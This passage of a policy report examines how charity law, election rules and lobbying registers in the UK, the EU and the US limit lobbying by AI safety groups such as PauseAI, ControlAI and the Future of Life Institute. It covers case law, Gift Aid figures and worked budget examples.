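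The Lords overruled the 1895 decision for two reasons. First, the society's main object was to change the law, which made it political. Lord Wright added that the society was free to go on campaigning, but that exempting it from tax would amount to a state subsidy. The U.S. Supreme Court used much the same argument in *Regan* in 1983. Second, the Lords thought the loss to medical research from a ban would far outweigh any moral improvement. Lord Porter alone dissented, because he saw the new law as only a means to the society's real purpose, preventing cruelty.

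The third case, *McGovern v Attorney-General* (reported in 1982), concerned a trust that Amnesty International's British trustees set up in 1977. Its purposes were to help needy prisoners of conscience and their families, secure prisoners' release, work to abolish torture and carry out research on human rights. The Charity Commission refused to register the trust, and Mr Justice Slade upheld the refusal.

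*Case Comment* (1983), a note on the decision in a Canadian journal, sets out his reasoning. Securing prisoners' release meant putting moral pressure on foreign governments, and an English court could not tell whether a foreign government's change in policy would be beneficial given all its local and international consequences. The research would have been charitable by itself, but in this trust it supported the political aims, so the whole trust failed.

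Slade also stated the part of the modern rule that allows political activity. If an organization's main purposes are all charitable, it does not lose its charitable status merely because its trustees may use political means to achieve them.

What counts as political has changed since then. After the Human Rights Act 1998, promoting human rights became an accepted charitable purpose, and CC9 now lists calling for the abolition of torture as an example of ordinary campaigning.

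### Whether courts really cannot judge

L. A. Sheridan, a law professor quoted in *Case Comment*, called Parker's reason "a strain on credulity", because few people are better qualified than judges to assess a change in the law. The anti-vivisection case supports Sheridan. The Lords adopted the principle that a court cannot judge whether a new law would benefit the public, yet in the same decision they judged that a ban on vivisection would not. Wright even rejected the argument that nobody can weigh a moral benefit against a material one, on the grounds that statesmen do so all the time.

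The separation of powers is a better defense of the rule. Moffat (2001), in *Charity, Politics and the Human Rights Act 1998*, explains that Slade also relied on the need for courts to leave lawmaking to Parliament and to keep public confidence in their impartiality. A judge who held that a ban on advanced AI would benefit the public would be taking a side in a political dispute.

Moffat suggests that the Human Rights Act weakened this defense, because judges must now decide whether controversial laws strike a fair balance between individual rights and community interests. The defense is also arguably irrelevant, because a court could ask whether advocating a change benefits the public without deciding whether the change itself would.

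Australia's highest court did roughly that in 2010. Aid/Watch, a group that campaigned for more effective foreign aid, won charitable status because a majority of the judges thought that lawful public debate about aid for the poor was itself beneficial, so they did not have to decide whether Aid/Watch was right. On similar reasoning, groups that want to halt AI development and groups that want to speed it up might both be charities, although the judges left open whether the principle extends to subjects outside the traditional categories of charity. The Australian approach addresses the concern about impartiality better than the English rule does, but it does not bind English courts.

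The English rule against political purposes has loosened slightly. In *The Human Dignity Trust v The Charity Commission For England and Wales* (2014), a tribunal ordered the Commission to register a trust that supports court cases against the criminalization of gay people. It held that litigation to interpret and protect constitutional rights benefits the public. The ruling is of little use to a group that wants a ban on some kind of AI, because no existing right or law contains such a ban for a court to enforce.

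### What trustees have to consider

CC9 sets no limit on the share of its money or time that a charity may spend on political activity, and a charity can temporarily commit all its resources to it. In one of CC9's examples, a long-established charity that protects an English village does this to fight a large development nearby. The trustees, who are legally responsible for running the charity, do not know how long the fight will last, but they review the decision regularly.

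The duration of a charity's political activity matters more than its cost. CC9 warns that activity with no realistic end date may start to look like the charity's purpose.

Before a campaign starts, the trustees need reasonable grounds to think it will support the charity's purposes. CC9 describes a charity for helping young people that paid for a newspaper advertisement about an anti-war demonstration. The Commission considered this a breach of trust because the advertisement was too distantly connected to the charity's purpose.

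The trustees must also weigh the likely benefits against the cost and the risks, including damage to the charity's reputation, and consider whether something other than campaigning would work better. They should know enough about their donors to notice an ulterior motive. For example, an AI safety charity might have reason to examine a large gift from an AI company more closely if the charity was campaigning for a rule that would mainly burden the company's competitors.

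Campaign material may be emotive or controversial, but it must be accurate and have a sound evidence base. The charity does not have to commission its own research.

A charity must also stay independent of political parties. It may support a policy that a party also supports, but it may not support the party or a candidate. The Charity Commission's *Political activity and campaigning by charities*, a shorter guide from 2022, tells charities to seek equal engagement with all the major parties. It also advises trustees to record in writing how they reached their decisions, because the Commission will consider what they could reasonably have known at the time.

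The same rules cover lobbying foreign governments, the European Union and the United Nations. Asking the UN for a treaty on AI is political activity, just as asking a member of Parliament for a bill is. English law has no equivalent of the American exception for treaties not yet under negotiation, but charities don't need one because the rules set no spending limit.

A charity that breaks these rules faces milder consequences than an American charity that lobbies too much. The Commission usually gives advice. In the case of the anti-war advertisement, it took no further action once the trustees had accepted the breach and given undertakings. Trustees who deliberately misuse substantial funds may have to repay them. The Commission removes organizations from the register of charities only in extreme cases, where they clearly exist for a political purpose.

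The Charity Commission kept to this approach in *Charities and campaigning* (2026), a February post ahead of the May elections in England and Wales. The Commission promised to stand by charities' right to campaign and said it would not be drawn into complaints meant to "weaponise" their legitimate work. It announced no new rules and referred charities to the existing guidance.

### A research charity's lobby day

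Suppose a British charity exists to advance research and public education on AI safety. It spends £300,000 a year, including £15,000 to bring sixty volunteers to Westminster to ask their MPs to support a bill. The method is acceptable, since CC9's example of a refugee charity's campaign includes a lobby of Parliament. The 5 percent share of spending and the volunteers' hours matter little, because research remains the charity's main work.

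The content of the bill matters more. A bill that would give independent researchers access to the most capable AI models obviously supports the charity's purpose of research and education. A bill that makes AI companies liable for harm is further from that purpose, and the trustees would need to explain the connection, perhaps by showing that liability would lead companies to pay for and publish more safety research. A charity whose purposes included protecting people from harm could support the liability bill much more easily.

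Staying neutral between parties is fairly simple on a lobby day, because volunteers meet their own MPs, whichever party the MPs belong to. If most volunteers live in seats held by one party, the charity could offer briefings to the other parties. It should tell volunteers not to praise a party or offer to help an MP get re-elected. It should also check that handouts cite a credible source for any claim that AI could cause human extinction, and that they do not present a disputed forecast as settled.

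The trustees could record all this in the minutes of one meeting, along with the cost, what they hoped to achieve and why they preferred a lobby day to a written briefing. They could hold the lobby day every year on the same basis.

### A group that exists only to win a ban

A group whose sole aim is a legal ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is in a very different position. Several examples in CC9 show where the boundary lies:

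| Organization | Can it be a charity? |
|---|---|
| Formed to oppose a new airport runway, against government policy | No |
| Protects the environment, and campaigns on airports as one activity among several | Yes |
| Formed to protect life by preventing all abortions, which would require a new law | No |
| Formed mainly to oppose the death penalty for adultery in certain countries | No |
| Promotes human rights generally, and opposes that penalty as part of its work | Yes |

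The group that wants a ban on superintelligence is in the same category as the runway and abortion groups. The English rule resembles the American rule against charities whose main objective can be achieved only through legislation, but it is stricter because a single political purpose disqualifies an organization even if all its other purposes are charitable.

The group could describe its purpose more broadly, as protecting people from dangerous AI. That would help only if its work were broader too, because under CC9 an organization that wants to campaign primarily through political activity cannot become a charity. A group that spent most of its time persuading AI companies to stop would have a better case, since pressure on private companies is not political activity.

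An AI group would still have to show that stopping superintelligence benefits the public, and the second reason in the anti-vivisection case could count against it. The Commission might weigh the medical advances people would lose against the dangers they would avoid. The anti-vivisection society offered no evidence of public benefit, while the tax authorities had strong evidence about medical research. The AI group could at least bring expert testimony about the risk of catastrophe. But the experts disagree, and it is hard to predict how the Commission or a court would weigh a disputed risk against likely benefits.

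### The ordinary company and the loss of Gift Aid

A group with a political purpose can set up an ordinary company instead of a charity. CC9 suggests a company limited by guarantee, which has members rather than shareholders and can bar itself from paying out profits. Such a company may campaign for a single law indefinitely and, within the limits of election law, support candidates.

Some charities work alongside a company of this kind, much as American charities work with 501(c)(4) organizations. The charity may pay only for work that serves its own purposes, so it must make sure its money does not fund the company's other campaigns.

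The main loss is Gift Aid, a tax relief that adds 25p to each £1 a UK taxpayer gives to a charity. The charity claims this from the government, and donors who pay higher rates of income tax can also claim some tax back for themselves. For a £100 gift, the figures are:

| Donor's top tax rate | Charity receives | Donor claims back | Real cost to the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £125 | £0 | £100 |
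| 40% | £125 | £25 | £75 |
| 45% | £125 | £31.25 | £68.75 |

A non-charitable company receives only what the donor gives. After tax relief, a donor who pays tax at 40 percent can give a charity £125 at a net cost of £75, which is two thirds more than the company would receive for the same £75. A charity receives a quarter more than a company from a basic-rate donor, so a campaign that depends on small gifts also loses substantial income by not being a charity.

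The company also pays corporation tax on any trading profit or investment income, and gifts to it in wills do not get the inheritance tax exemption that gifts to charities get.

### PauseAI UK and ControlAI

PauseAI UK, the British branch of the PauseAI movement, ran the closest British equivalent to the Washington lobby day. It invited volunteers to Parliament on June 23, 2026 to ask their MPs to support its campaign for a liability bill. Volunteers were to email their MPs beforehand to arrange meetings, but anyone who got no reply could still come and fill out a "green card", which parliamentary staff take to the MP in the chamber to request a meeting on the spot. The event page listed 12 people as going.

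The group's other parliamentary work includes an open letter signed by 63 British politicians, according to *One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026), a review by its director. The group also proposed a debate on AI safety that MPs held in December 2025, wrote a memo that went to every MP beforehand, and drafted some of the speeches. A charity could have written the memo, since CC9 allows charities to brief MPs, but it would need to take more care over its independence if it drafted speeches.

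PauseAI UK would have trouble registering as a charity if it described itself as it does now. It wrote in a funding appeal that it exists to turn public concern into "a focused political force", which the Commission could read as a political purpose.

PauseAI UK's legal form is uncertain. CorpSignals' *Pauseai Uk Ltd*, a commercial copy of data from the official register at Companies House, lists an active company of that name, limited by guarantee and founded on December 28, 2023. Miller is not its listed director, and it last reported current assets of £557, so it may not be the body that runs the campaign. Even if it is, its legal form doesn't show whether it is a charity, because a company limited by guarantee can also register as one.

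According to Miller, PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, and PauseAI Global had paid all of it. PauseAI Global's *Legal Information* describes the organization as a Dutch foundation with charitable tax status in the Netherlands, whose goal is to "mitigate the most catastrophic risks of AI".

PauseAI is turning its national branches into separate legal entities that raise their own money, and PauseAI Global could fund the British branch only until the end of June 2026. If PauseAI UK were a charity and all its donors were British taxpayers, it could cover £100,000 of costs with £80,000 in gifts and £20,000 in Gift Aid. As a non-charitable company, it would have to raise the full £100,000 from donors.

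ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence and also works in the United States, has focused on persuading individual MPs. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes an amendment that would require the government to report on the possible causes of AI emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru sponsored it, including two who had signed up to ControlAI's campaign.

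A charity would need support from several parties to show its independence, but such support would not make ControlAI eligible to be a charity, because eligibility depends on its purposes. If its governing document makes a ban on superintelligence its purpose, it cannot be a charity. The public registers at Companies House and the Charity Commission would show whether it is a company, a charity or both.

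### Elections and lobbying registers

Election law applies to both charities and companies. *Charities and campaigning on political issues* (2025), from Scotland's charity regulator, OSCR, summarizes the UK-wide rules for non-party campaigners, meaning groups that campaign around elections without standing candidates. A group must register with the Electoral Commission before it spends more than £10,000, including staff costs, on regulated campaigning. Spending counts if a reasonable person would think the activity was meant to influence how people vote. Spending on some activities, such as leaflets, counts only if they also reach the public, which doesn't include the group's members and committed supporters.

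A lobby day would not normally count, because volunteers are trying to persuade MPs, not voters. A leaflet telling voters which local candidates support a ban on superintelligence could count, even if it recommended nobody. The Charity Commission's *Charities, Elections and Referendums* warns that a charity may follow all of the Commission's guidance and still have to register because of such material.

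The rules usually cover the year before a general election, and a group may not know that the year has begun. The prime minister announced the July 2024 election six weeks ahead, when the regulated period had already run for more than ten months. A group that campaigns publicly on AI should therefore keep records of its spending at all times. The Communications Act 2003 also bans political advertisements on television and radio, even when no election is near.

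British lobbying registration is much narrower than the American system. A 2014 act created a register for consultant lobbyists, who are paid to contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of a client. Employees of a charity or campaign group do not have to register, because they speak for their employer rather than a client. The government reasoned that ministers already publish whom they meet, and that only a consultant's clients would otherwise stay hidden. The register does not cover contact with ordinary MPs, so a lobby day at Westminster does not appear on it even if a consultant runs the event. Scotland has a broader register, on which charities must record some in-person and video-call lobbying of members of the Scottish Parliament, ministers and their advisers.

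The main recent addition is the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which began in July 2025. Its general rules on political lobbying cover people who act at the direction of a foreign state. A British group would not have to register just because it received money or instructions from a private foundation abroad, such as PauseAI Global. The American law on foreign agents is broader and can apply to work for any foreign organization.

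## The EU Transparency Register

The European Union does not limit how much a nonprofit may lobby its institutions, though a group may have to list itself in the Transparency Register to get certain meetings. The register has no effect on charitable tax status, which each country decides under its own law. Donors to PauseAI Global, for example, can deduct their gifts under Dutch law. An American charity that lobbies in Brussels must still stay within its US lobbying limit, because the substantial-part test also covers foreign laws.

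The European Commission, the European Parliament and the Council run the register together. The Commission proposes EU laws, and the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopt them. According to the Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2025), the Parliament and the Commission started the joint register in 2011, and the Council became a full partner in 2021.

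The European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021) sets out the current rules. Its full title describes the register as mandatory, but the register's guidelines call registration voluntary. The descriptions differ because the agreement binds the institutions, not the lobbyists. The institutions have promised to refuse certain meetings and other access to unregistered groups. A group that never asks for that access can stay off the register without breaking any rule.

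### What the agreement covers

The agreement applies to people and groups that try to influence EU policy, laws or decisions. Covered activities include meeting officials, answering consultations, running public campaigns and writing position papers, amendments or open letters. Research counts too if its aim is to influence policy.

The register's definition of covered activities is much broader than the American definition of lobbying under the 501(h) election. It includes publishing a balanced study to persuade the Parliament to require AI testing, and asking the EU to open talks on an AI treaty. A charity that did the same in Washington would usually not have to count the cost toward its 501(h) limit.

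The agreement does not cover unplanned encounters, private social meetings, most legal representation, or replies to specific requests from EU institutions for facts, data or expertise. An AI researcher can therefore answer an EU official's question about testing methods without registering. The American exception for technical advice is narrower.

For a lobby day, the most relevant exemption covers individuals who act "in a strictly personal capacity and not in association with others". The EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* explain that it does not cover people who join together to represent an interest, for example in a grassroots movement.

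### Which meetings require registration

The Commission is the strictest of the three institutions. Commissioners and their personal advisers may meet only registered groups. Since January 1, 2025, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) has applied the same rule to managers, from the secretary-general down to heads of unit. The manager's department must publish minutes within two weeks of each meeting, with the main points and positions but not the names of the people who attended for the group.

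Members of the European Parliament have more freedom. The European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure* (2023) recommends, but does not require, that they "should only meet" registered groups. However, they must publish all scheduled meetings with interest groups about parliamentary business, whether or not the group is registered, including meetings that an assistant attends in their place. A member may keep a meeting confidential for compelling reasons, such as someone's safety, but must declare it to the Parliament's president.

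The Parliament is stricter about events and access to its buildings. The EU Transparency Register's list of conditions marks registration as compulsory for events in the Parliament but not for ordinary meetings with members.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the regulation of contacts* (2021) requires registration for meetings with the most senior officials of the Council's secretariat, for its briefings and for speaking at its public events. The Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2022) also lists meetings with the ambassador or deputy ambassador of the country that holds the Council's rotating presidency.

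| Activity | Must the group register first? |
|---|---|
| Meeting a commissioner, a commissioner's adviser or a Commission manager | Yes |
| Meeting a member of the Parliament or an assistant | No, but members are advised to meet only registered groups |
| Speaking at a parliamentary committee's public hearing | Yes |
| Organizing or speaking at an event in the Parliament | Yes |
| Attending a meeting of an intergroup (an informal cross-party group of members) in the Parliament | Yes |
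| Getting a long-term access badge for the Parliament | Yes |
| Meeting the secretary-general or a director-general of the Council's secretariat | Yes |

### What a nonprofit must disclose

According to the guidelines, the registration form takes 20 to 30 minutes if the group has its information ready. The group must state its goals, list its memberships and affiliates, and name the person legally responsible for it and the person in charge of its EU relations. It must also give the titles of the EU laws and policies it is trying to influence, such as "AI Act", because "artificial intelligence" would be too general.

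The group also estimates how much time people, including interns and unpaid volunteers, spend on these activities. There is no minimum, so a group with one person lobbying for a few hours a week should still register.

A nonprofit that does not represent commercial interests must give its total budget, its main types of funding and any EU grants toward its operating costs. It has to name each funder whose contributions in a year exceed both €10,000 and 10 percent of its budget. The threshold therefore rises with the size of the group:

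| Total annual budget | Group must name anyone who gave more than |
|---|---|
| €50,000 | €10,000 |
| €300,000 | €30,000 |
| €1 million | €100,000 |
| €5 million | €500,000 |

A donor who gives a group €90,000 will appear in the register if the group's budget is €300,000, but not if it is €1 million. The register still provides more information about funders than American lobbying reports, which usually don't name donors.

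A nonprofit in this category must report its total budget but not what it spends on lobbying. Groups that register as promoting their own or their members' interests, such as companies and trade associations, must estimate their lobbying costs within a range.

Every registrant has to update its entry once a year. If it misses the deadline, the register suspends the entry and removes it two weeks later.

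### Breaking the code of conduct

Registrants agree to follow a 16-rule code of conduct. They must identify themselves and the organization they represent, keep their information accurate, and avoid dishonesty, undue pressure and offensive language. They must also tell their staff and representatives about the code, so the organizer of a lobby day should cover it in volunteer training.

Anyone can file a complaint against a registered group within a year of an alleged breach, with supporting evidence. The group has 20 working days to respond. If the secretariat finds a breach, it can give the group another 20 working days to correct it, issue a formal warning or remove the group from the register. In serious cases it can also publish the sanction and bar the group from registering again for up to two years. The group may ask the register's management board to review those additional sanctions.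 If the group disagrees with the board's decision, it can go to the EU's Court of Justice or complain to the European Ombudsman.

Unlike the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, the agreement does not provide for fines. A two-year ban would seriously hurt a policy institute that relies on meetings at the Commission. It would matter much less to a protest group whose volunteers mostly visit members of the Parliament, because those visits do not require registration.

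### A letter, a lobby day and a conference

A citizen who writes alone to a member of the European Parliament about AI does not have to register. If a campaign group persuades a thousand people to send similar letters, the group should describe this grassroots campaign in its register entry, but the letter writers do not need entries of their own.

Suppose the group instead brings thirty volunteers to Brussels to ask members of the European Parliament to support a treaty on AI. Because the volunteers are acting together, they cannot rely on the exemption for individuals, even if each one meets a member from their own country. But under the agreement, what people do solely on behalf of an association they belong to counts as the association's activity, so one registration for the group is enough.

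The group could hold these meetings without registering, but some members of the European Parliament might follow the recommendation and refuse. The group would have to register if the volunteers also wanted to see a head of unit at the Commission. Under the Parliament's access rules, a member's invited visitors must stay with the member or an accredited assistant while in the building, so the volunteers could not walk from office to office by themselves.

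The volunteers' time is hard to report accurately. If all thirty spend two eight-hour days on the trip, that totals 480 hours, or about 0.23 of a full-time job over a year. The form has only five levels for each person's time, and the lowest is 10 percent. Entering every volunteer at that level would show three full-time jobs, about 13 times the real figure. The guidelines call for a good-faith estimate and allow rounding, so the group should explain its numbers in the form's text box.

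Stricter rules apply to conferences inside the Parliament. Its governing Bureau adopted them on June 12, 2023, and they took effect a month later. A May 2023 draft, the European Parliament's *Rules governing the participation of interest representatives in events* (2023), required outside groups that organize events to register, as well as most invited speakers and moderators from such groups, but not people who only sit in the audience. The draft was more lenient about speakers at events run through a political group, but according to Agence Europe's *Active participation of lobbyists in internal European Parliament events*, the adopted rules also cover lobbyists who take an active part in those events or in events organized by individual members.

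PauseAI held a conference in the European Parliament on February 23, 2026. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* describes speeches by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and by PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, who asked members of the Parliament to support a pause in the development of superintelligence. Risto Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on AI risks, also took part. Several members spoke, including Brando Benifei and Saskia Bricmont.

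If Fournes and Uuk took part as invited speakers, the 2023 rules required PauseAI to register before Fournes spoke and the Future of Life Institute to register before Uuk did. Russell's position is less clear. A professor who speaks only for himself may fall within the exemption for individuals, but speaking as part of a group's campaign looks more like acting in association with others. The members of the Parliament did not need to register. PauseAI's account does not mention registration, so it does not show whether anyone registered.

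About 100 people protested outside the Parliament that afternoon. PauseAI had invited them to call on the EU to start negotiations for a global treaty to pause frontier AI development. A group does not need to register to protest in a public square, but a registered group should list the protest among its activities if it aimed to influence EU policy.

### AI safety groups in the German register

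National lobbying registers can also apply. Germany's covers lobbying of the federal government and the parliament, the Bundestag, and it can include foreign charities. The Bundestag lobby register's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) shows that the Future of Life Institute, an American 501(c)(3) with an address in California, registered in January 2022 and updated its entry in June 2026.

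The institute also used the Bundestag lobby register to declare its work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. It wanted the code to require testing by qualified, independent outsiders. The EU agreement covers attempts to influence EU policy wherever they take place, so a campaign aimed at officials in Berlin can fall under both registers.

PauseAI Germany joined the Bundestag lobby register in January 2026 as a citizens' movement. It reported 101 members, all individuals, and named seven people who lobby for it. For 2025 it declared no donations, membership fees, lobbying costs or staff time. It seeks an international ban on developing superintelligence, which governments would lift only with strong public support and broad scientific agreement that development is safe.

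The group could have been active despite the zeros. The German form covers the time of people employed in lobbying, whereas the EU form also includes volunteers. PauseAI Germany states in its entry that it contacts members of the European Parliament and takes part in EU consultations, both of which the EU agreement covers.

Anyone can search the EU register for PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute or ControlAI. But a search for a national branch may find nothing even if the organization has registered, because one entry should cover all its branches. ControlAI would need an entry to meet a European commissioner, but not to campaign among British MPs.

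### Criticism and reform

In 2024 the European Court of Auditors criticized the register for letting groups choose their own category, which affects what they must disclose. A nonprofit with a €1 million budget, €800,000 of it from one donor, should name that donor. But if it registers as promoting its own interests, it can leave the donor out and report a range for its lobbying costs instead. The auditors also found that the register's website lacked important information, including data on individual meetings with members of the Parliament.

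The guidelines partly address both complaints. They tell groups to choose a category by their main activity, whatever their legal form, and the secretariat checks new applications and may ask for more information. Entries now also give access to meetings that members of the Parliament have scheduled. The secretariat must still notice when a category is wrong, which is hard when the missing information is a donor's name.

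Readers also cannot reliably match published meetings to register entries. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* found that members record the same organization under different names. Only slightly over half of members follow the practice that would solve this.

The institutions have mostly responded by extending the rules to more officials. The Commission changed its rules in January 2025, and in May the Parliament adopted its *Rules on conditionality and on the declaration and publication of meetings* (2025), which apply to its managers' meetings with interest groups. The 2021 agreement required the three institutions to review it by July 2, 2025.

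In December 2023 the Commission proposed a separate directive that would require organizations to register nationally if they lobby in the EU on behalf of non-EU governments. As proposed, it is narrower than the American law on foreign agents. It would not normally cover an American AI safety group that lobbied in Brussels on its own behalf with money from private donors.

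## How legal form shapes which AI safety groups run lobby days

Legal form alone does not determine which AI safety groups hold lobby days. Although 501(c)(4) organizations may lobby without limit, PauseAI US, a small charity, brought dozens of volunteers to Congress in April 2026.

The table compares it with six other groups that work on AI policy in the United States. Three of them have had little or no mention so far. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research charity that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies Congress for AI safety laws. Encode, which calls itself "a small advocacy team", works on federal and state bills.

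| Group | Legal form | Latest annual spending | Lobbying limit if it elected | Lobbying reported to Congress | Brings volunteers to lawmakers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | 501(c)(3) charity | $249,000 (2024) | About $50,000 | Not found | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | 501(c)(3) charity | $46.2 million (2025) | $1 million | About $450,000 up to March 2026 | None found |
| MIRI | 501(c)(3) charity | Not found | Not found | Not found | None found |
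| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 501(c)(4) | $2.4 million (2024) | No limit | Total not found | None found |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 501(c)(4) | Not found | No limit | $2.1 million or $2.81 million | None found |
| Encode | Not found | Not found | Not found | $50,000 in one quarter of 2025 | None found |
| ControlAI US | 501(c)(4) | Not found | No limit | Total not found | None found |

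These figures don't show whether the three charities have made the 501(h) election, which would appear on Schedule C of their tax returns. The last column is the least reliable, because a group can take ten volunteers to a state capitol without anyone writing about it.

### PauseAI US and its limit

PauseAI US took in $288,000 in 2024 and spent $249,000, according to LucidoData, a database of nonprofit tax returns. If it had made the 501(h) election, it could have spent up to $49,800 on lobbying, including at most $12,450 on grassroots lobbying. Its actual spending may have been somewhat higher, because Manifund was its fiscal sponsor for part of that period and some costs may have gone through Manifund's accounts. The group later projected a budget of $440,000, which would raise the overall limit to $88,000.

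One participant in the April 2026 event mentioned a "limited lobbying budget", which suggests that the group counts its lobbying in dollars, as charities under the election do. But the remark is secondhand and doesn't prove that the group has made the election.

It would have good reason to. In late 2024 the group had three full-time employees, who together would work about 6,000 hours a year. If its lobbyist spent the whole year lobbying and sixty volunteers gave two days each, lobbying would take up 2,960 of 6,960 hours, or 43 percent. Counting the group's other volunteers, who also hand out flyers and run social events, would lower that share, but probably not enough for a lawyer to call it safe under the substantial-part test.

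The election would not settle whether PauseAI US has an aim that only a law can achieve. Its tax return gives its purpose as helping to bring about an indefinite global pause on frontier AI development "through education of all stakeholders", including people in the industry. On its fundraising page on Every.org, a donation platform, the group says it advocates a treaty but does not need to win one to do good, because most of its effect will probably come from changing which policies people take seriously. Both statements help its case, but the same page also calls constituents' meetings critical to enacting legislation, which the IRS could cite against it. The IRS has recognized the group as a charity, so it presumably accepted some version of the educational account, but it can reconsider if the group's work turns out not to match that account.

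### How much of a lobbyist's job fits under the limit

The late-2024 plan budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries. One of the three employees was Felix De Simone, whom PauseAI US described as its dedicated lobbyist. The plan doesn't give individual salaries, so suppose the lobbyist's job cost a third of the salary budget plus a third of the $24,000 in operating costs, or about $94,700 a year. Suppose also that the group spent $10,000 on other lobbying costs, such as printing and travel grants, and that no other employee lobbied.

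| | At 2024 spending ($249,000) | At the planned budget ($299,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying limit | $49,800 | $59,800 |
| Left after $10,000 of other costs | $39,800 | $49,800 |
| Share of the lobbyist's job that fits | 42% | 53% |

The lobbyist could therefore lobby for two to two and a half days a week before the group owed any tax. If the whole job counted as lobbying, the group would exceed its limit by about $44,900 at the planned budget and owe about $11,200 a year in tax. Its lobbying spending would also be above 150 percent of the limit, so it would eventually lose its tax exemption if it continued.

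Part of the job almost certainly wouldn't count as lobbying, though. In an appeal for donations, PauseAI US (2024) reported that De Simone had spoken to 16 congressional offices since August and planned to speak to more than 50 others over the next six months. He chose offices from both parties, focusing on the committees that handle science and technology. Many had not heard before of AI escaping human control, and he spent much of his time discussing that risk and whether countries could enforce a treaty. Under the election, a general briefing isn't lobbying, and neither is a request for a treaty that the government has not begun to negotiate.

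De Simone also ran workshops where members of the public wrote to California legislators about SB 1047, a state AI safety bill. Those workshops were probably grassroots lobbying, which has a much lower spending limit. At the 2024 level, that limit would be $12,450, enough to pay for only about seven weeks of the lobbyist's time.

The same ceiling limits the group's phone campaigns. PauseAI US says it has prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails to lawmakers. It has tried to raise $10,000 for two years' use of software that would connect callers to their representatives and record the calls. If it used the software only to get the public to call about bills, the $5,000 annual cost would take up 40 percent of the 2024 grassroots ceiling, not counting pay for anyone running the campaign.

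### Why volunteers use up less of the limit

PauseAI US reports holding 194 meetings with lawmakers, but doesn't give the dates or say how many its own staff attended. The Center for AI Policy, which had a much bigger budget, counted 406 before it closed, although the two groups may have counted differently.

How much of its limit a group uses depends more on who attends the meetings than on how many there are. The lobbyist's time costs about $47 an hour, based on $94,700 for a 2,000-hour year. If all 194 meetings were about a bill and an employee spent four hours on each, including preparation and follow-up, the meetings would use about $36,700 of the group's limit. If volunteers attended instead and an employee spent one hour arranging each meeting, they would use about $9,200.

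The cost of training volunteers has to be added to the second figure, but the group can train sixty people in one Sunday session. Using volunteers is a real advantage for a small charity only under the 501(h) election. Under the substantial-part test, it would increase the amount of lobbying that counts against the charity, because several volunteers usually attend each meeting and all of their hours count.

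Paying volunteers would remove much of the legal advantage of using them. Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, wrote in 2024 that the head of PauseAI Global wanted to pay volunteers stipends, which was easy to do in the Netherlands, while she preferred to hire employees to coordinate unpaid volunteers. US law favors her approach. A $200 stipend for each of sixty volunteers would cost $12,000, nearly a quarter of PauseAI US's 2024 lobbying limit, and might make some of them lobbyists under the disclosure law. Elmore also gave US lobbying law as a reason the American and global groups are separate legal entities.

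### Charities with room to spare

Legal limits do not seem to be what keeps charities from holding lobby days. If they were, the charities that could legally do the most additional lobbying should be the most likely to hold them. The Future of Life Institute could do far more than PauseAI US but has not, as far as is publicly known, held a lobby day.

The institute spent $17.4 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's compilation of its tax filings, *Future Of Life Institute*. Its audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 show spending of $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. Its limit under the election would be $1 million in both years, because the limit stops rising at $17 million of spending and the institute spent more than that even without the grants.

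The Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes the institute's executive director, supplied 99 percent of the institute's income in 2025. Most charities with a single donor are private foundations, but the institute qualifies as a supporting organization, a charity whose role is to support other public charities. Its freedom to lobby depends on this classification, which a new group with one rich backer might not get.

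The institute hired the law firm Dentons to lobby for it. congress.wiki, a site that compiles lobbying disclosures, puts the cost at about $450,000 through March 2026 and lists five quarterly reports, which suggests about $90,000 a quarter, or $360,000 a year. That excludes lobbying by the institute's own staff. The institute paid its director of US policy about $203,000 in salary and benefits in 2024. If half of that also counted toward its limit, it would still have more than $500,000 left each year, enough for about fifteen lobby days at the $35,000 per day in the earlier hypothetical budget.

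This estimate is rough. The institute spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications in 2025, and if some of that went to urging the public to contact Congress about a bill, it could reach the $250,000 grassroots ceiling long before the overall limit. The institute may also not have elected to use these limits, since it is large enough to lobby more under the default test. But it pays a law firm $360,000 a year, so it could afford a lobby day.

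MIRI has said that its charitable status limits its lobbying, as it does for every charity. Without figures for MIRI's spending and lobbying, we can't tell how near the limit it is. If it spent $5 million a year and had made the 501(h) election, for example, it could spend up to $400,000 on lobbying. A charity can reasonably dislike counting its lobbying hours, or worry that only a treaty can achieve its aim, but neither concern would rule out one lobby day a year.

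### 501(c)(4)s without lobby days

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund can spend all its money on lobbying. It took in $3.58 million in 2024 and spent $2.39 million, according to Siviq, a database of nonprofits. In 2023, its first year, it spent $139,000 and had two employees, according to Cause IQ's profile of the fund. The profile lists lobbying, policy research, workshops and conferences among the fund's programs, but no volunteer visits to lawmakers. A charity with the fund's 2024 budget could have spent about $270,000 on lobbying, enough for several lobby days, so the fund would not need its current legal form to run one.

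Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by former member of Congress Brad Carson, lobbies on a larger scale. Published totals for its lobbying spending differ. Legis1, which tracks lobbying, puts it at $2.81 million since April 2024, while Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation* gives $2.1 million. The lower figure may be older, since both seem to be running totals. Double counting could also inflate a total, because a group that employs lobbyists includes its payments to outside firms in its own reports, and the firms report the same money as income. Checking the individual quarterly reports is the only way to settle which figure is right. Until then, Legis1's is the better one to use because it has a starting date, but it is best treated as an upper estimate.

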